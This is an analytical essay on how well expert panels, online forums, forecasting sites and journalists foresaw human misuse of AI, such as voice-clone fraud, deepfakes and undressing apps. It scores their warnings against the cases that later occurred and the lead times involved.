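In February 2017 about three dozen people met in Oxford for two days to discuss how "bad actors" might use AI. Most worked at universities, AI companies or research institutes, and their fields included drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which has 26 authors, presented the findings a year later.

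*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* considered AI that already existed, at least as a laboratory demonstration, or that was plausible within five years (by February 2023). This limit applied to the technology, and the report gave no dates for the harms. It also said that its scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", since some might prove impossible in five years and others might be possible but never happen. Scoring them as predictions is therefore a little harsh, but the report was meant to get governments and researchers to act on them.

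Their main argument concerns cost. Software that does a task more cheaply than a person, and that anyone can copy, lets more people carry out an attack and lets each of them do it more often. It also makes it worthwhile to attack people who were previously not worth the trouble. Attackers can stay anonymous and at a distance from their victims, which may make them more willing to do harm. Brundage and colleagues applied this reasoning to several kinds of deception:

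- Spear phishing is phishing with a message written for one particular person. It works better than bulk phishing but takes skilled research, so attackers have had to choose between reaching many people and convincing a few. AI would make that choice less stark, and attackers might no longer even need to speak the victim's language.
- Cloned voices might become indistinguishable from real ones, and criminals would have obvious uses for Lyrebird's forthcoming service. A chatbot might win a victim's trust in a long conversation and "perhaps eventually" appear as somebody else in a video chat.
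- Forgers might make realistic videos of state leaders saying inflammatory things. People caught on genuine recordings could then deny them more easily, a point that Chesney and Citron made in the same month.
- Propagandists might send personalised messages to voters in swing districts, pick out influential people to recruit or deceive, and flood the internet with false or merely distracting material.

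"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" barely mentions sexual images. The words "pornography", "sexual" and "nude" appear nowhere in its roughly one hundred pages. One paragraph, at the end of the chapter on political security, mentions face-swapped "adult videos". Brundage and colleagues included it because the videos had appeared while they were writing. They noted that the Reddit forums labelled the videos as fictitious, and saw their realism as an early sign that people might one day stop believing what they see, but they wrote nothing about the women in the videos.

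Their report came out about ten weeks after Motherboard first covered the videos, so it gave no advance warning of them. Its 26 authors had relevant information, though. They included Gregory Allen, who had mentioned a celebrity sex tape in the Wired essay of July 2017, and Peter Eckersley, who had talked to Motherboard about deepfakes in December 2017.

The paper's argument about cost would also have predicted undressing apps, had it been applied to them. Cheap software for faking nudes lets more people make them, and makes it worthwhile to make them of a girl known only to her classmates. The points about anonymity and distance apply too. But the paper's example of distance was military drone operators, and its example of unskilled people gaining new abilities was self-aiming rifles.

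*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) said that the crackdown by Reddit and other sites had probably slowed the spread of face swapping, at least among less sophisticated users. MrDeepFakes soon replaced the Reddit forum, but nobody can tell how many people gave up after the ban. The report also discussed whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay findings that others could misuse. OpenAI, which employed three of the report's 26 authors in 2018, delayed the release of its full GPT-2 model a year later because of concerns about misuse.

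### Ranking crimes at University College London

In February 2019 University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop on AI and future crime. The 31 participants were 14 academics, ten people from the police, defence and government, and seven from private companies. Most were based in Britain. The workshop was meant to let policymakers act before new "crime harvests" occur, according to UCL's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020). The organisers looked mainly at the next 15 years, to 2034.

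They had gathered examples of crimes beforehand from research papers, news and even fiction. Participants then worked in groups of four to six and judged each crime on four questions:

1. How much harm would it do to victims or society?
2. How far would it achieve the criminal's aim, whether money, terror or a ruined reputation? The organisers called this criminal profit.
3. How achievable was it, given the technology and data it needed?
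4. How hard would it be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable?

For each question, each group arranged notes on a grid of 16 spaces in seven columns, running from least to most worrying. The outermost columns had room for one note each and the middle column for four, so a group could not rate everything as extreme. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the six groups' results and made the four scales comparable.

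A crime's threat score combines its ratings for harm (*H*), criminal profit (*P*), achievability (*A*) and difficulty of defeat (*D*). The score is the smaller of *A* + *D*, which stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and *H* + *P*, which stands for how bad it would be. A crime that participants rate low on harm and profit therefore scores low, however easy it is to commit. If *A* + *D* is 2 but *H* + *P* is −0.5, the crime scores −0.5 and ranks below a crime with 0.4 on both sums.

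The scores are also relative, so one crime would rank first even if none were serious. Ranking first also does not mean that a crime is probable.

Impersonation with faked sound or video ranked highest, with high ratings on all four questions. Participants thought people trusted their eyes and ears too readily. They imagined criminals posing as somebody's child in a video call to elderly parents, asking by telephone for access to secure systems, or faking a public figure's misconduct. They judged these crimes hard to stop because detection software might not keep up and fakes could spread by many uncontrolled routes. The only effective defence might be for people to distrust what they see, which would itself damage society and make it easier to discredit genuine evidence. Profit received the lowest of the four ratings because participants expected individuals to be easier to rob than institutions.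 The first documented victim, about a month after the workshop, was a company, the British energy firm.

The highest group included five other crimes: using driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disrupting AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and AI-written fake news. News of GPT-2 broke during the workshop and strengthened the case that such fake news was achievable.

Sexual images of private people were not ranked because they were not one of the categories. The organisers counted 18 categories, though they described 20. A fake nude might count as impersonation, but none of the examples under that heading is sexual. The nearest category, AI-assisted stalking, also covered domestic abuse and coercive relationships, and was placed in the lowest group. The organisers explained that such crimes can be extremely damaging, but that each concerns a single person, with "no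 meaningful scope for operating at scale".

That judgement was out of date by the time UCL published the ranking. Days earlier, by the end of July 2020, users of the Telegram undressing bot had posted more than 100,000 fake nudes. The participants seem to have thought of scale as one criminal attacking thousands of people. The bot's thousands of users together reached the same numbers, even though each might target only a few women.

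The organisers acknowledged that participants usually rated severe harm to one person below harm to many people, even when the harm to many was milder or poorly defined. They also thought that worries at the time about election interference and disinformation had influenced the results.

### Europol, a United Nations institute and a security company

The third exercise, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in November 2020. It was a joint report by the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations' crime research institute UNICRI and the European police agency Europol. They had held a workshop that March for cybercrime investigators, members of the International Criminal Court and advisers to Europol.

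Its best feature is that it separates documented misuse from misuse for which there was no evidence yet. To find documented cases, the researchers searched VirusTotal, an online service that checks files for malicious code, for malware built with three popular machine-learning toolkits. They also searched Trend Micro's own records for malware that connected to commercial AI services. Neither search found any.

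This helps to test the only prediction in the 2018 report with a short deadline. Brundage and colleagues cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. About three years later, specialists with access to a large collection of malware found no example of AI in it. The respondents may still have been right, because a criminal can use AI to write a message or choose a target without building it into malware, and Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol conceded that they could not rule out cases they had missed.

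Underground forums provided better evidence. Criminals there discussed password-guessing tools and rented out software that solved the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots. One post advertised a program to clone a voice from a five-second recording.

The chapter on future misuse describes several frauds that later became familiar. Callers might clone a friend's voice to make a fake distress call more convincing. Criminals might write phishing messages in less common languages, or imitate a chief executive's writing style to trick staff into making a payment. Somebody might use a synthetic face and voice to pass a bank's video identity check, and the researchers had already heard anecdotes of manipulated video in such checks. They thought GPT-3, which OpenAI had released that June, could be "in terms of impact, the next deepfake".

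None of the scenarios in that chapter involves sexual images. A separate case study on deepfakes lists harassing and humiliating people online among the possible harms. It also notes that there had been surprisingly few reports of malicious deepfakes "apart from" non-consensual pornography. That is accurate, but it treats pornography as an exception, when pornography made up nearly all known deepfake videos by Deeptrace's count.

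### Claims and outcomes

The table compares the panels' main claims about deception with the cases in earlier sections. Each date is for the first documented case or, where no first case is firmly established, for the best available evidence.

| Panel | Claim | Horizon | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | Impersonation with cloned voices | Technology within five years | Probably happened: the British energy firm | March 2019 |
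| Brundage and colleagues | Posing as another person in a video chat | "Perhaps eventually" | Happened: Arup | Early 2024 |
| Brundage and colleagues | Tailored phishing, even in languages the attacker doesn't speak | Technology within five years | Partly: fraudsters use ChatGPT to translate, but people still run the scams | Reported February 2026 |
| Brundage and colleagues | Realistic videos of state leaders | Technology within five years | Partly: the Slovak fake was a sound recording of a party leader | September 2023 |
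| Brundage and colleagues | Propaganda personalised for each voter | Technology within five years | Not shown: Indian campaigns tailored videos to caste and occupation | 2024 |
| UCL workshop, published August 2020 | Posing as a child to elderly parents | 15 years | Largely: families describe cloned voices on the telephone, mostly without proof | 2023 |
| UCL workshop | Blackmail on a large scale | 15 years | Unclear: 1,764 AI-related extortion complaints to the FBI, of every kind | 2025 |
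| UCL workshop | AI-written fake news | 15 years | Happened, though most covert campaigns reached few people | May 2024 |
| UCL workshop | Abuse of single individuals cannot grow in scale | 15 years | Wrong for fake nudes | July 2020 |
| Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, November 2020 | Distress calls in a friend's cloned voice | Future, no date | Largely, with the same lack of proof | 2023 |
| Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol | Phishing and spam in less common languages | Future, no date | Partly: a scam aimed at Indonesians, through advertisements and chat | Reported February 2026 |
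| Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol | Text generators as "the next deepfake" | Future, no date | Too vague to score | Does not apply |

The voice fraud came 13 months after the 2018 report, well within its five-year horizon. The Slovak recording and the Arup call came several months to a year after that period ended. Both would still count as correct under the 30% margin that Kott and Perconti cite, which extends a five-year deadline by 18 months. That is a good record for a report that was not meant to be read as a forecast.

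Some of the other entries are hard to mark as failures because their horizons are long. A UCL participant who expected mass blackmail could still say in 2033 that it was coming. The claim about individual abuse ruled something out, so one example was enough to refute it.

### What the 2026 assessment records as established

Bengio and colleagues drew on far more people than the earlier panels did. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. Five of the 26 authors from 2018, including Miles Brundage, were among the informal reviewers.

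Their summary lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well-documented misuses. The earlier panels had forecast fraud and blackmail in some detail, but intimate imagery was missing from the 2018 scenarios and had no category at UCL. The evidence on propaganda is weaker. It comes from experiments, in which AI-made content can be as effective as content that people write. This weaker evidence is consistent with the poor results of most campaigns that OpenAI has exposed.

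The cyberattacks forecast in 2018 as coming "soon" have also now been documented. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies showing that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real operations. This evidence accumulated years after most of the Black Hat respondents had expected attackers to start using AI.

The 2026 assessment is in places too cautious a forecast to test. Its summary describes three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030: it could slow or level off, continue at the current rate, or speed up dramatically. Any outcome would fit one of them. Elsewhere the assessment aims to be more specific, using scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. It also explains that certainty is difficult because evidence about risks emerges more slowly than the systems improve, so governments must choose between acting early on poor information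 and waiting while people are harmed.

The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, which could cause trouble later. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and so leaves out subjects such as bias and privacy that the 2025 edition included. It still covers intimate imagery, but a strict reading of its own rule would exclude much of this material, because undressing apps have never needed frontier AI and the abuse grew as old techniques became cheap and easy to use.

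### How the panels came to miss it

The choice of participants explains part of the gap. Nobody on the Oxford list gave an affiliation with a police force, a school or a group that helps victims of abuse. UCL invited the police and the Home Office, but nobody from a charity. The 2020 workshop consisted mostly of cybercrime specialists, who were well placed to foresee the kinds of fraud they would handle at work. Adam Dodge, who worked with victims of domestic abuse, was training Californian detectives about sexual fakes at about the time of the UCL workshop.

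A panel also tends to rate what the organisers put in front of it. At UCL, each session began with a briefing on crimes the organisers had already identified. Groups could add other crimes, but only if someone thought of them and persuaded the rest of the group. Having six groups work separately was a sensible precaution against one forceful speaker, but it could not correct an omission in the briefings all six had heard.

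Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use broadly, though this mattered less than it might seem to. Their definition included threats to the security of an individual, so it would cover a woman whose former partner fakes a nude of her. But they sorted threats into digital, physical and political security, and her case fits none of these comfortably. They put face-swapped pornography under political security, where the obvious question was how it would affect public trust in video.

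None of the three panels gave a date or probability for any individual scenario. Participants at UCL rated how achievable each crime was, which doesn't distinguish a fraud that was a month away from one that might need another decade of engineering. A police force could learn from the ranking that impersonation mattered most, but not whether to train staff that year or in 2030.

Panels are also slow to publish. The Oxford group took a year to turn its workshop into a report, UCL took nearly 18 months, and Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol took about eight months. The Oxford workshop met nine months before the Reddit videos appeared, and Brundage and colleagues do not report whether anyone there raised the possibility of sexual fakes. The UCL participants discussed impersonation by phone a month before the theft from the energy firm, but their ranking appeared only 17 months after it.

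## Did informal technical communities see further than formal assessments?

On 19 March 2016 a member of MetaFilter, a general discussion site, posted a link to the Face2Face demonstration. A day later another member predicted that a company's head of finance would get a "video voicemail" from the chief executive ordering a wire transfer, and that the video would be an old press release with new words dubbed in (MetaFilter, *Face the future*, 2016). Bateman described much the same crime four years after this prediction, and Arup lost its $25 million nearly eight years after it.

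A fair test of whether programmers and hobbyists saw further than governments and expert panels has to count all the comments in a thread. The usual evidence is comments like this one, picked because they came true, which reveal little about the people who wrote the rest.

### Two Slashdot threads, sixteen years apart

Slashdot's readers discussed voice copying at length twice, in a July 2001 thread that mindpixel started about AT&T's Natural Voices and in an April 2017 thread that followed Tashkinov's *Lyrebird Claims It Can Recreate Anyone's Voice* (2017). The archived pages list 299 and 121 comments and display about 100 and 75 of them in full. The table covers the comments displayed in full, and its counts are approximate because jokes are sometimes hard to tell from warnings.

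| Comments that | July 2001 | April 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| are displayed in full | about 100 | about 75 |
| name a misuse | about 15 | about 10 |
| name fraud or scams | 1 | 1 |
| put a date on a misuse | 1, half in jest | 0 |
| dismiss the danger | 6 | 1 outright, and about 10 that mock the voices as robotic |

Most comments in both threads were about something else. In 2001 people compared the program with older speech software and typed Shakespeare into AT&T's demonstration page. In 2017 the longest discussion was about whether film stars would lose work.

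The liveliest argument about misuse in 2001 concerned the army. One poster imagined terrorists copying a general's voice and phoning "the poor kid on guard duty" to get into a base. A former soldier replied that guards go by an access list, and described turning away a very senior officer whom everyone in the room had recognised. Others pointed out that orders need code words. Somebody answered that bosses don't send attachments saying "I love you" either, but people had believed the emails that spread a computer virus that way the year before.

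The soldier was right about armies, as far as anyone knows. In 2025, *Will a deepfake impersonating a White House official*, a question on the play-money market Manifold, asked whether such a fake would lead to a military incident involving American troops by 7 October. Traders at one point put the chance at 11%, and no such incident happened. But the poster who mentioned the virus understood why people without an access list would fall for a familiar voice, and the first documented victim was a company.

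Another poster asked what would happen if somebody published a recording of a congressman, then in the news, confessing to murder. Three people answered that courts already require a live witness to vouch for a recording, or that perjury laws cover the problem. Their replies were sensible about trials but did not address a recording that only had to fool the public for two days, like the Slovak one in 2023.

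The New York Times article under discussion had raised the possibility that such voices might trick people into thinking that somebody they knew was calling. None of the displayed comments addressed this. The closest was a poster who mentioned "fraud" and "social engineering" (manipulating people into giving something away) without describing either. Many of the commenters had probably not read the article, because the newspaper's website required registration. Only one poster suggested a date. He was not worried about anyone faking his voice "yet" but advised waiting for next year, and the first documented fraud came seventeen years after the thread.

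A 2017 comment headed "scammers rejoice" correctly predicted that scammers would use voice cloning, but the poster expected them to copy the victim's own voice. In an existing scam, callers tricked people into saying "yes", apparently so that they could use the recording as consent. With Lyrebird, the poster wrote, a scammer would only have to keep the victim talking for a minute. None of the displayed comments described a caller using the voice of a grandson or a chief executive.

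A few comments away, another poster thought that nobody would have to worry about computer-made impersonations "for a long, long, time". The British energy firm lost its money 23 months later. The poster was judging by the sound of the samples, and on that measure the forecast was not so bad, since Lyu declared cloned voices indistinguishable from real ones only at the end of 2025, in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025). But the poster wrongly assumed that criminals would wait for voices that good. A reader commenting on Schneier's *The Future of Forgeries* (2017) saw this more clearly in July 2017, writing that fooling the "untrained ear" was just as big a concern.

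The only numerical forecast in the 2017 thread was that a decent open-source copy of Lyrebird would appear in about a month. It did not cover what people would do with the software.

### Other threads from 2016 and 2017

Slashdot's *Adobe Is Working On 'Photoshop For Audio'* (November 2016), a post about Adobe's VoCo, drew 161 comments. The top-rated one predicted that police would use the program to manufacture evidence. Others expected people to defeat voice locks, or asked whether a politician caught saying something horrible could claim that the recording had been "Audio Photoshopped". Apparently nobody thought of scammers using cloned voices to ask people for money by phone. Miessler's *Adobe Just Broke Voice Authentication* (2016), a post on a security blog, missed this too. Its example was an attacker who records somebody in a café and then uses the voice to command their phone or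 open their front door.

The Face2Face thread on MetaFilter was much better, though it has fewer than thirty comments. Besides the fake order from a chief executive, it contains a clear account of what Chesney and Citron, 23 months later, would call the liar's dividend. One member pointed out that anyone could now say that Donald Trump had never made the remarks he was filmed making. Another expected people to say "That's not my sex tape". A third replied that nobody needed computers for this, and linked to a news story in which Trump's campaign denied what a video seemed to show. That objection has also held up well, since there is still little evidence that deepfakes have made such denials more effective.

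On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers and start-up founders, the same demonstration mostly produced awe. HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Face2Face*, a collection of every comment that linked to the video, shows the tone changing in 2017, after Adobe and Lyrebird demonstrated that voices could be copied too. One commenter noted that it would be easy to connect a cloned voice to a chatbot and an automated calling service "to scam people over the phone". Another imagined the next generation of high school bullying, in which a boy whose girlfriend has left him takes her videos from YouTube, builds a copy of her face and voice, and posts a clip of her listing the sexual things she misses about him.

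That comment was written between January and October 2017, before the first Reddit videos and about six years before the cases in Almendralejo and Westfield. It is the only warning from before the Reddit videos that names a school pupil as the likely perpetrator, and Dodge, Bowden and all three expert panels later failed to do so. The commenter expected a fake confession, because Face2Face and Lyrebird could make people appear to say things they had not said, but pupils ended up using software that undressed a photograph.

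Other threads contained nothing useful. The comments on Boing Boing's *The future of fake news is real-time video manipulation* (2017) are mostly jokes about films and television. People who work on the risks of AI do not seem to have done much better. Effective altruists put a good deal of money and effort into reducing those risks, but in a discussion of *Desensitizing Deepfakes* on their forum, one commenter guessed that most members thought of deepfakes as "a weird branch of the porn industry, or a minor political annoyance".

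### Hindsight selection, with numbers

The two Slashdot threads display about 175 comments in total. Two of them, roughly 1%, mention fraud or scams, and neither describes the fraud that criminals later committed. Quoting "scammers rejoice" as proof of the community's foresight leaves out the comments that don't mention fraud.

It would be fairer to consider only the 25 or so comments that name a misuse at all. Suppose that voice copying could plausibly lead to ten kinds of harm, such as forged confessions, faked orders and fraud, and that each of the 25 commenters picked one at random. The chance that at least one of them picks fraud is

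1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

So a thread of this size would have a 93% chance of containing a correct forecast even if everyone in it were guessing. On average two or three people would pick fraud, and two did. The choice of ten possible harms is arbitrary, but with twenty the chance is still 72%. One right comment is therefore no evidence of foresight. Right comments would be evidence if they were much more common than guessing would produce, or too detailed to be likely guesses. The MetaFilter comment about the head of finance and the Hacker News comment about the schoolboy are probably detailed enough, because each names a perpetrator or pretext, a victim and a source of material.

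Slashdot and MetaFilter both let members vote on comments, but the votes would not have reliably pointed a reader at the time to the accurate warnings. On Slashdot, where scores go up to 5, "scammers rejoice" got a 4, and so did a comment asking whether Lyrebird could do the actress Fran Drescher. On MetaFilter, the warning about a fake order from the chief executive got one vote, a joke about a Supreme Court justice's wrestling name got five, and the remark that "the political monkeywrenching possibilities are endless" got seven. The top-rated fear in the VoCo thread was police forging evidence, which was not what happened in any of the sexual fakes, frauds or campaign recordings that followed.

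One good counterexample comes from a December 2017 Slashdot thread about Sandra Upson's Wired article. A poster argued that criminals would start faking live video once renting the computing power cost less than they could make from the attempt. Readers gave the post the maximum score of 5. Similar reasoning about price would have put companies ahead of families as victims, and the post came more than a year before the first documented voice fraud. But the poster gave no figures for the cost or the takings, and expected that only "the most gullible" would be fooled once people knew of the danger.

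A reader who trusted the votes in these threads would have found one good argument and missed the two best scenarios. The sample is small, and voters on such sites reward wit as much as accuracy. But without the votes, readers would have had to rely on their own judgement, and anyone whose judgement was good enough to pick the right comment out of 175 would have had little need for the thread.

### Forecasting platforms

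Some informal communities avoid this problem by design. Metaculus, a website where members put probabilities on questions about the future, records every forecast, including the wrong ones. It also combines the members' estimates into one community prediction, so nobody has to choose which member to believe.

Three of Metaculus' questions on deepfakes have clear results. *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate* used nearly the same terms as the cocktail bet that Hwang and others made in 2018, with a threshold of 2 million views. Its 81 forecasters gave a final probability of 20%, and the answer was no. *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) asked whether a damaging deepfake would reach the front page of a major news source. Its 211 forecasters gave a final probability of 75%, and the answer was yes. *Will a politician claim they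 lost a major election* (2023) asked whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a major election defeat on a deepfake before 2025. Its 187 forecasters gave a final probability of 1%, and the answer was no.

The last result is the worst of the three, though it looks like the best. The 1% forecast was easy at the end of December 2024 because almost no time was left for a politician to make the claim. Improve the News' *Fake Biden Robocall Tells New Hampshire Voters to Skip Primary*, a news summary, reported that the community had put the chance at 80% in January 2024, when the fake Biden call went out.

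Metaculus publishes a "baseline score" averaged over the time a question is open. For a yes-or-no question, the score at any moment is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability the community gives to the answer that turns out to be right. A constant forecast of 50% scores zero. Solving for *p* gives the constant forecast that would have earned the same average score.

| Question | Final forecast of "yes" | Answer | Baseline score | Equivalent constant probability on the right answer |
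|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate deepfake with 2 million views, 2018 | 20% | No | 63.2 | 77% |
| Damaging deepfake on a front page, 2023 | 75% | Yes | 30.8 | 62% |
| Politician blames a defeat on a deepfake, by the end of 2024 | 1% | No | −51.7 | 35% |

On the third question, the community's forecast was less accurate than a coin toss. Across Metaculus, too, forecasts were less accurate over the whole time a question was open than at the moment it resolved. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* reports Brier scores of 0.126 for the whole period and 0.092 at resolution. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better.

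Three questions are too few to rank Metaculus against anybody. Its forecasters were rightly sceptical about 2018, unlike much of the press, but like nearly everyone else they were too alarmed about 2024.

The choice of questions is more revealing than the scores. The questions were about candidates, elections and front pages, and nobody seems to have asked about fake nudes, undressing apps or cloned voices used for theft. A platform can only score the questions its members think to ask, and these members shared the experts' preoccupation with politics. Voice fraud would have been a good subject in 2018, because insurers and police could have confirmed the answer.

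### Communities that built the tools

Some of the people making predictions in these forums were also making the software. When a critic on Hacker News accused Lyrebird of breaking its own ethical guidelines by publishing a fake Obama to advertise itself, somebody from the company replied that it had made an exception for Obama and Trump to raise public awareness, and otherwise let users copy only their own voices. Lyrebird had published a warning about impersonation but, as Sophos noted, was also promising to offer the technology to anyone. Ryan Hoover similarly wrote in the comments on Hodgins' *Lyrebird Beta* that fake news was about to get much scarier, and added in the next sentence, "Looking forward to playing with this later today".

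The clearest case is the Reddit forum where face-swapped pornography began. In early 2018 Samantha Cole told KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, that members were discussing whether they could make it of people they knew, using pictures from Facebook or Instagram. Some soon did. The Next Web (2018) reported that members took only six weeks to add scripts that made the process easier. FakeApp's maker also announced a plan to let users one day make a swap with one button.

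Statements like these are useful warnings, but they show what their writers planned to do, not skill at forecasting. The members of r/deepfakes knew sooner than any panel that women who were not public figures would be victims, because they were choosing the victims. They predicted poorly what they did not control, such as whether their hobby would remain mostly creative and positive.

Builders were also sometimes vague. A founder of a synthetic video company, who had gone into business with one of the researchers behind Face2Face, told Hacker News that people would be able to make Hollywood films on a laptop "in X years", without giving a number. On abuse, the founder wrote only that bad actors would do bad things with the technology, as they do with smartphones and cars. *Commoditisation of AI, digital forgery and the end of trust* (2018), a post on a technical blog, complained in March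 that people in technology discussed forgery "only at a philosophical level".

### Journalists, advocates and legal scholars

Journalists and the security specialists they interviewed foresaw several harms better than either hobbyists or institutions did. The New York Times described calls in a familiar voice in 2001, but about a hundred technically minded readers did not notice. In comments on the VoCo announcement, programmers worried about courts and voice locks, whereas Archer News' *Magic voice editor stirs concern*, an article in the security trade press, said that stolen voices would be convenient for the grandparent scam and for staged kidnappings. Matt Lewis of the security company NCC Group told Archer News that he expected attackers to pose as friends or loved ones. The article described the family frauds of 2023 more exactly than anything in the Slashdot threads.

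Some technical readers missed Citron's point that a fake nude does harm even when nobody believes it. One commenter on an early Sophos article about deepfake pornography advised anybody threatened with fake nudes to "just say they're fake". But another asked what would happen when people started using children's faces.

In January 2018 a MetaFilter member predicted in *AI-Generated Fake/Revenge Porn is Becoming Increasingly Easy to Do* (2018) that nobody would do anything as long as the victims were women. Reddit closed its deepfakes forum twelve days later, so the prediction was literally wrong, but it fairly described how little attention the subject would get from the experts who were then writing about forgeries of presidents.

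Some journalists were less perceptive. Like most of the press, The Economist (1 July 2017) worried about public trust in recordings, and newspapers did more than anyone to spread the alarm about elections. The reporters who did well had usually asked someone with direct knowledge of an existing crime, such as a fraud specialist, an advocate or a user of the forum. Programmers in a discussion thread knew a lot about software but little about grandparent scams.

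### Comparing the groups

The table lists the earliest clear warning traced to each group for each of five harms. Earlier warnings may have appeared in threads that no longer exist.

| Harm | Informal communities | Formal assessments | Journalists, advocates and legal scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake boss orders a payment | MetaFilter, March 2016 | Bateman, July 2020 | Reports of the first case, 2019 |
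| A call in a relative's voice | Schneier, May 2017, if a professional's blog counts | UCL workshop, published August 2020 | The New York Times, July 2001 |
| People deny genuine recordings | MetaFilter, March 2016 | Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | Chesney and Citron, February 2018 |
| A pupil makes sexual fakes of a schoolmate | Hacker News, 2017 | None before the cases | IBTimes UK, January 2018, about a user collecting a classmate's pictures |
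| Lifelike artificial images of child abuse | None traced | US Congress, 1996 | None traced |

The best informal comments were more specific than the panels' assessments. UCL's participants rated "impersonation" as a category, while a MetaFilter commenter described who would receive an impersonator's message and what it would tell them to do. The average comment, however, was far worse than the average page of a panel's report. Formal assessments were most specific when one person with relevant experience wrote them, as Bateman did, and when they dealt with the law. In 1996, for example, senators correctly identified the clause that the Supreme Court would strike down.

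None of these groups predicted timing well. Commenters in the informal threads guessed "next year", "a month" and "a long, long, time". The panels dated none of their scenarios, and journalists mostly wrote "soon". Only the forecasting platforms routinely estimated the probability of an event by a deadline, but they did so for the wrong harms.

The informal groups' clearest advantage is speed. The MetaFilter comment appeared a day after the thread opened, whereas the panels took many months to publish. Speed explains some of the gap in the table, but not the gap on school pupils, since no panel's report mentioned them.

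The informal warnings had no visible effect on policy. In May 2017, a reader commenting on Schneier's post about Lyrebird proposed that governments pay to train ordinary people, including grandparents and young children, to check who they were talking to. Another advised never trusting anyone who asks for a favour by telephone. Both ideas were good, but officials had no reason to read them. A forecast from an institution, by contrast, has a named source, contact details and someone whose job is to answer questions about it. The 1996 findings became a federal law, Sensity's report on the Telegram bot led to an Italian investigation, and Reddit acted after two months of press coverage. Even Dodge's warning reached the detectives he was training.

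Some people in informal technical communities foresaw particular harms before formal assessments did, but the communities as a whole did not see further. For fraud by a fake boss, the denial of genuine recordings and sexual fakes among school pupils, somebody in a public technical discussion described the harm in recognisable detail before any formal assessment did. These descriptions came about four years earlier for the fake boss and about two for the denials, and no formal assessment described the school cases before they happened. However, they were scattered among hundreds of others that looked just as plausible. Most members were not trying to forecast anything, those who did made mostly wrong or untestable guesses, and members' votes seldom picked out the right ones. Congress was decades ahead of these communities on images of child abuse, as a newspaper was on calls from relatives.

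## What the lead times imply for forecasting misuse

Most of these harms were described before they arrived, whether in a newspaper, a Senate report or a forum thread. But to prepare, a school, bank or legislature also needs to know roughly when a harm will arrive. The table therefore separates warnings that a harm was possible from warnings that it was near or had already begun. It uses the arrival and spread dates from the earlier sections. For faked politicians, "spread" means AI-made campaign advertising.

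| Harm | Warning that it was possible | Lead to first case | Lead to spread | Warning that it was near or had begun | Outcome of that warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped sexual videos | None traced | – | – | Allen, July 2017 | Right: first videos 4 months later |
| Undressing apps | Dodge and Cerciusx, January 2019 | 5 months | 5 years 7 months | Bowden, June 2019 | Right, but after DeepNude's release |
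| Artificial images of child abuse | O'Connor, April 2002 | Nearly 21 years | 22 years 8 months | Di Gregory, June 1996 | Over 26 years too early |
| Fraud with cloned voices | The New York Times, July 2001 | 17 years 8 months | 24 years 5 months | Bateman, July 2020 | Right, but after the first cases |
| Faked politicians | Chesney and Citron, February 2018 | 5 years 7 months | 8 years 8 months | Bettors on "yes", June 2018 | Wrong: nothing by the end of 2018 |
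| Machine-written propaganda | OpenAI, February 2019 | 5 years 3 months | 7 years 8 months | Europol, April 2022 | Probably wrong about 2026 |

The warnings that a harm was possible were mostly right about what people would do, but readers could not have told from the wording when it would happen. The warnings came between five months and nearly 21 years before the first case.

Allen's was the only warning of a near-term harm that came true without an earlier case to draw on, and a faked sex tape was only one of Allen's three examples. Bowden and Bateman were right because they described something that had already begun.

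Some people also said that a harm was still far off. The scientists whom The New York Times consulted in 2001 and the Senate committee of 2003 were right for well over a decade, but the Slashdot poster who saw no danger from voice cloning for "a long, long, time" was wrong within two years. A forecast of "not yet" is right every year until the harm arrives, so the record of the scientists and the committee is weak evidence that they would have noticed when things changed.

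### Events that came just before the spread

A forecaster could watch for events that let many more people use a technique, rather than rely on warnings. Examples include the release of open code or a one-click program, a smaller required sample and a lower price.

| Event | Date | What followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeApp lets people without programming skills swap faces | January 2018 | r/deepfakes passes 91,000 followers | About three weeks |
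| A free Telegram bot undresses people from one photograph | July 2019 | Users post more than 100,000 fake nudes | One year |
| Image generators reach the public | 2022 | Offenders make realistic artificial pictures of child abuse | About a year or less |
| Free video generators appear | 2025 | The Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-made abuse videos rises from 13 to 3,443 | Within the year |
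| X lets users edit any photograph with AI | End of 2025 | Grok alters thousands of pictures an hour | About two weeks |
| OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 | November 2019 | No documented wave of misuse | – |
| Face swapping and voice cloning become cheap | By 2020 | Few election deepfakes before 2023 | – |

In the first five rows, many people already wanted what the new tool offered. Members of r/celebfakes were sharing faked nudes before FakeApp, and forum users were paying for fakes of their classmates before the Telegram bot. In the last two rows, potential users had cheaper alternatives or a reputation to lose. Easier access seems to be a good signal of misuse only where people are already committing the abuse by hand or asking others to do it.

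These examples are subject to hindsight selection too, since I chose them knowing what came next. Nobody has counted the easy-to-use programs that led to nothing. Press coverage also explains part of r/deepfakes' growth.

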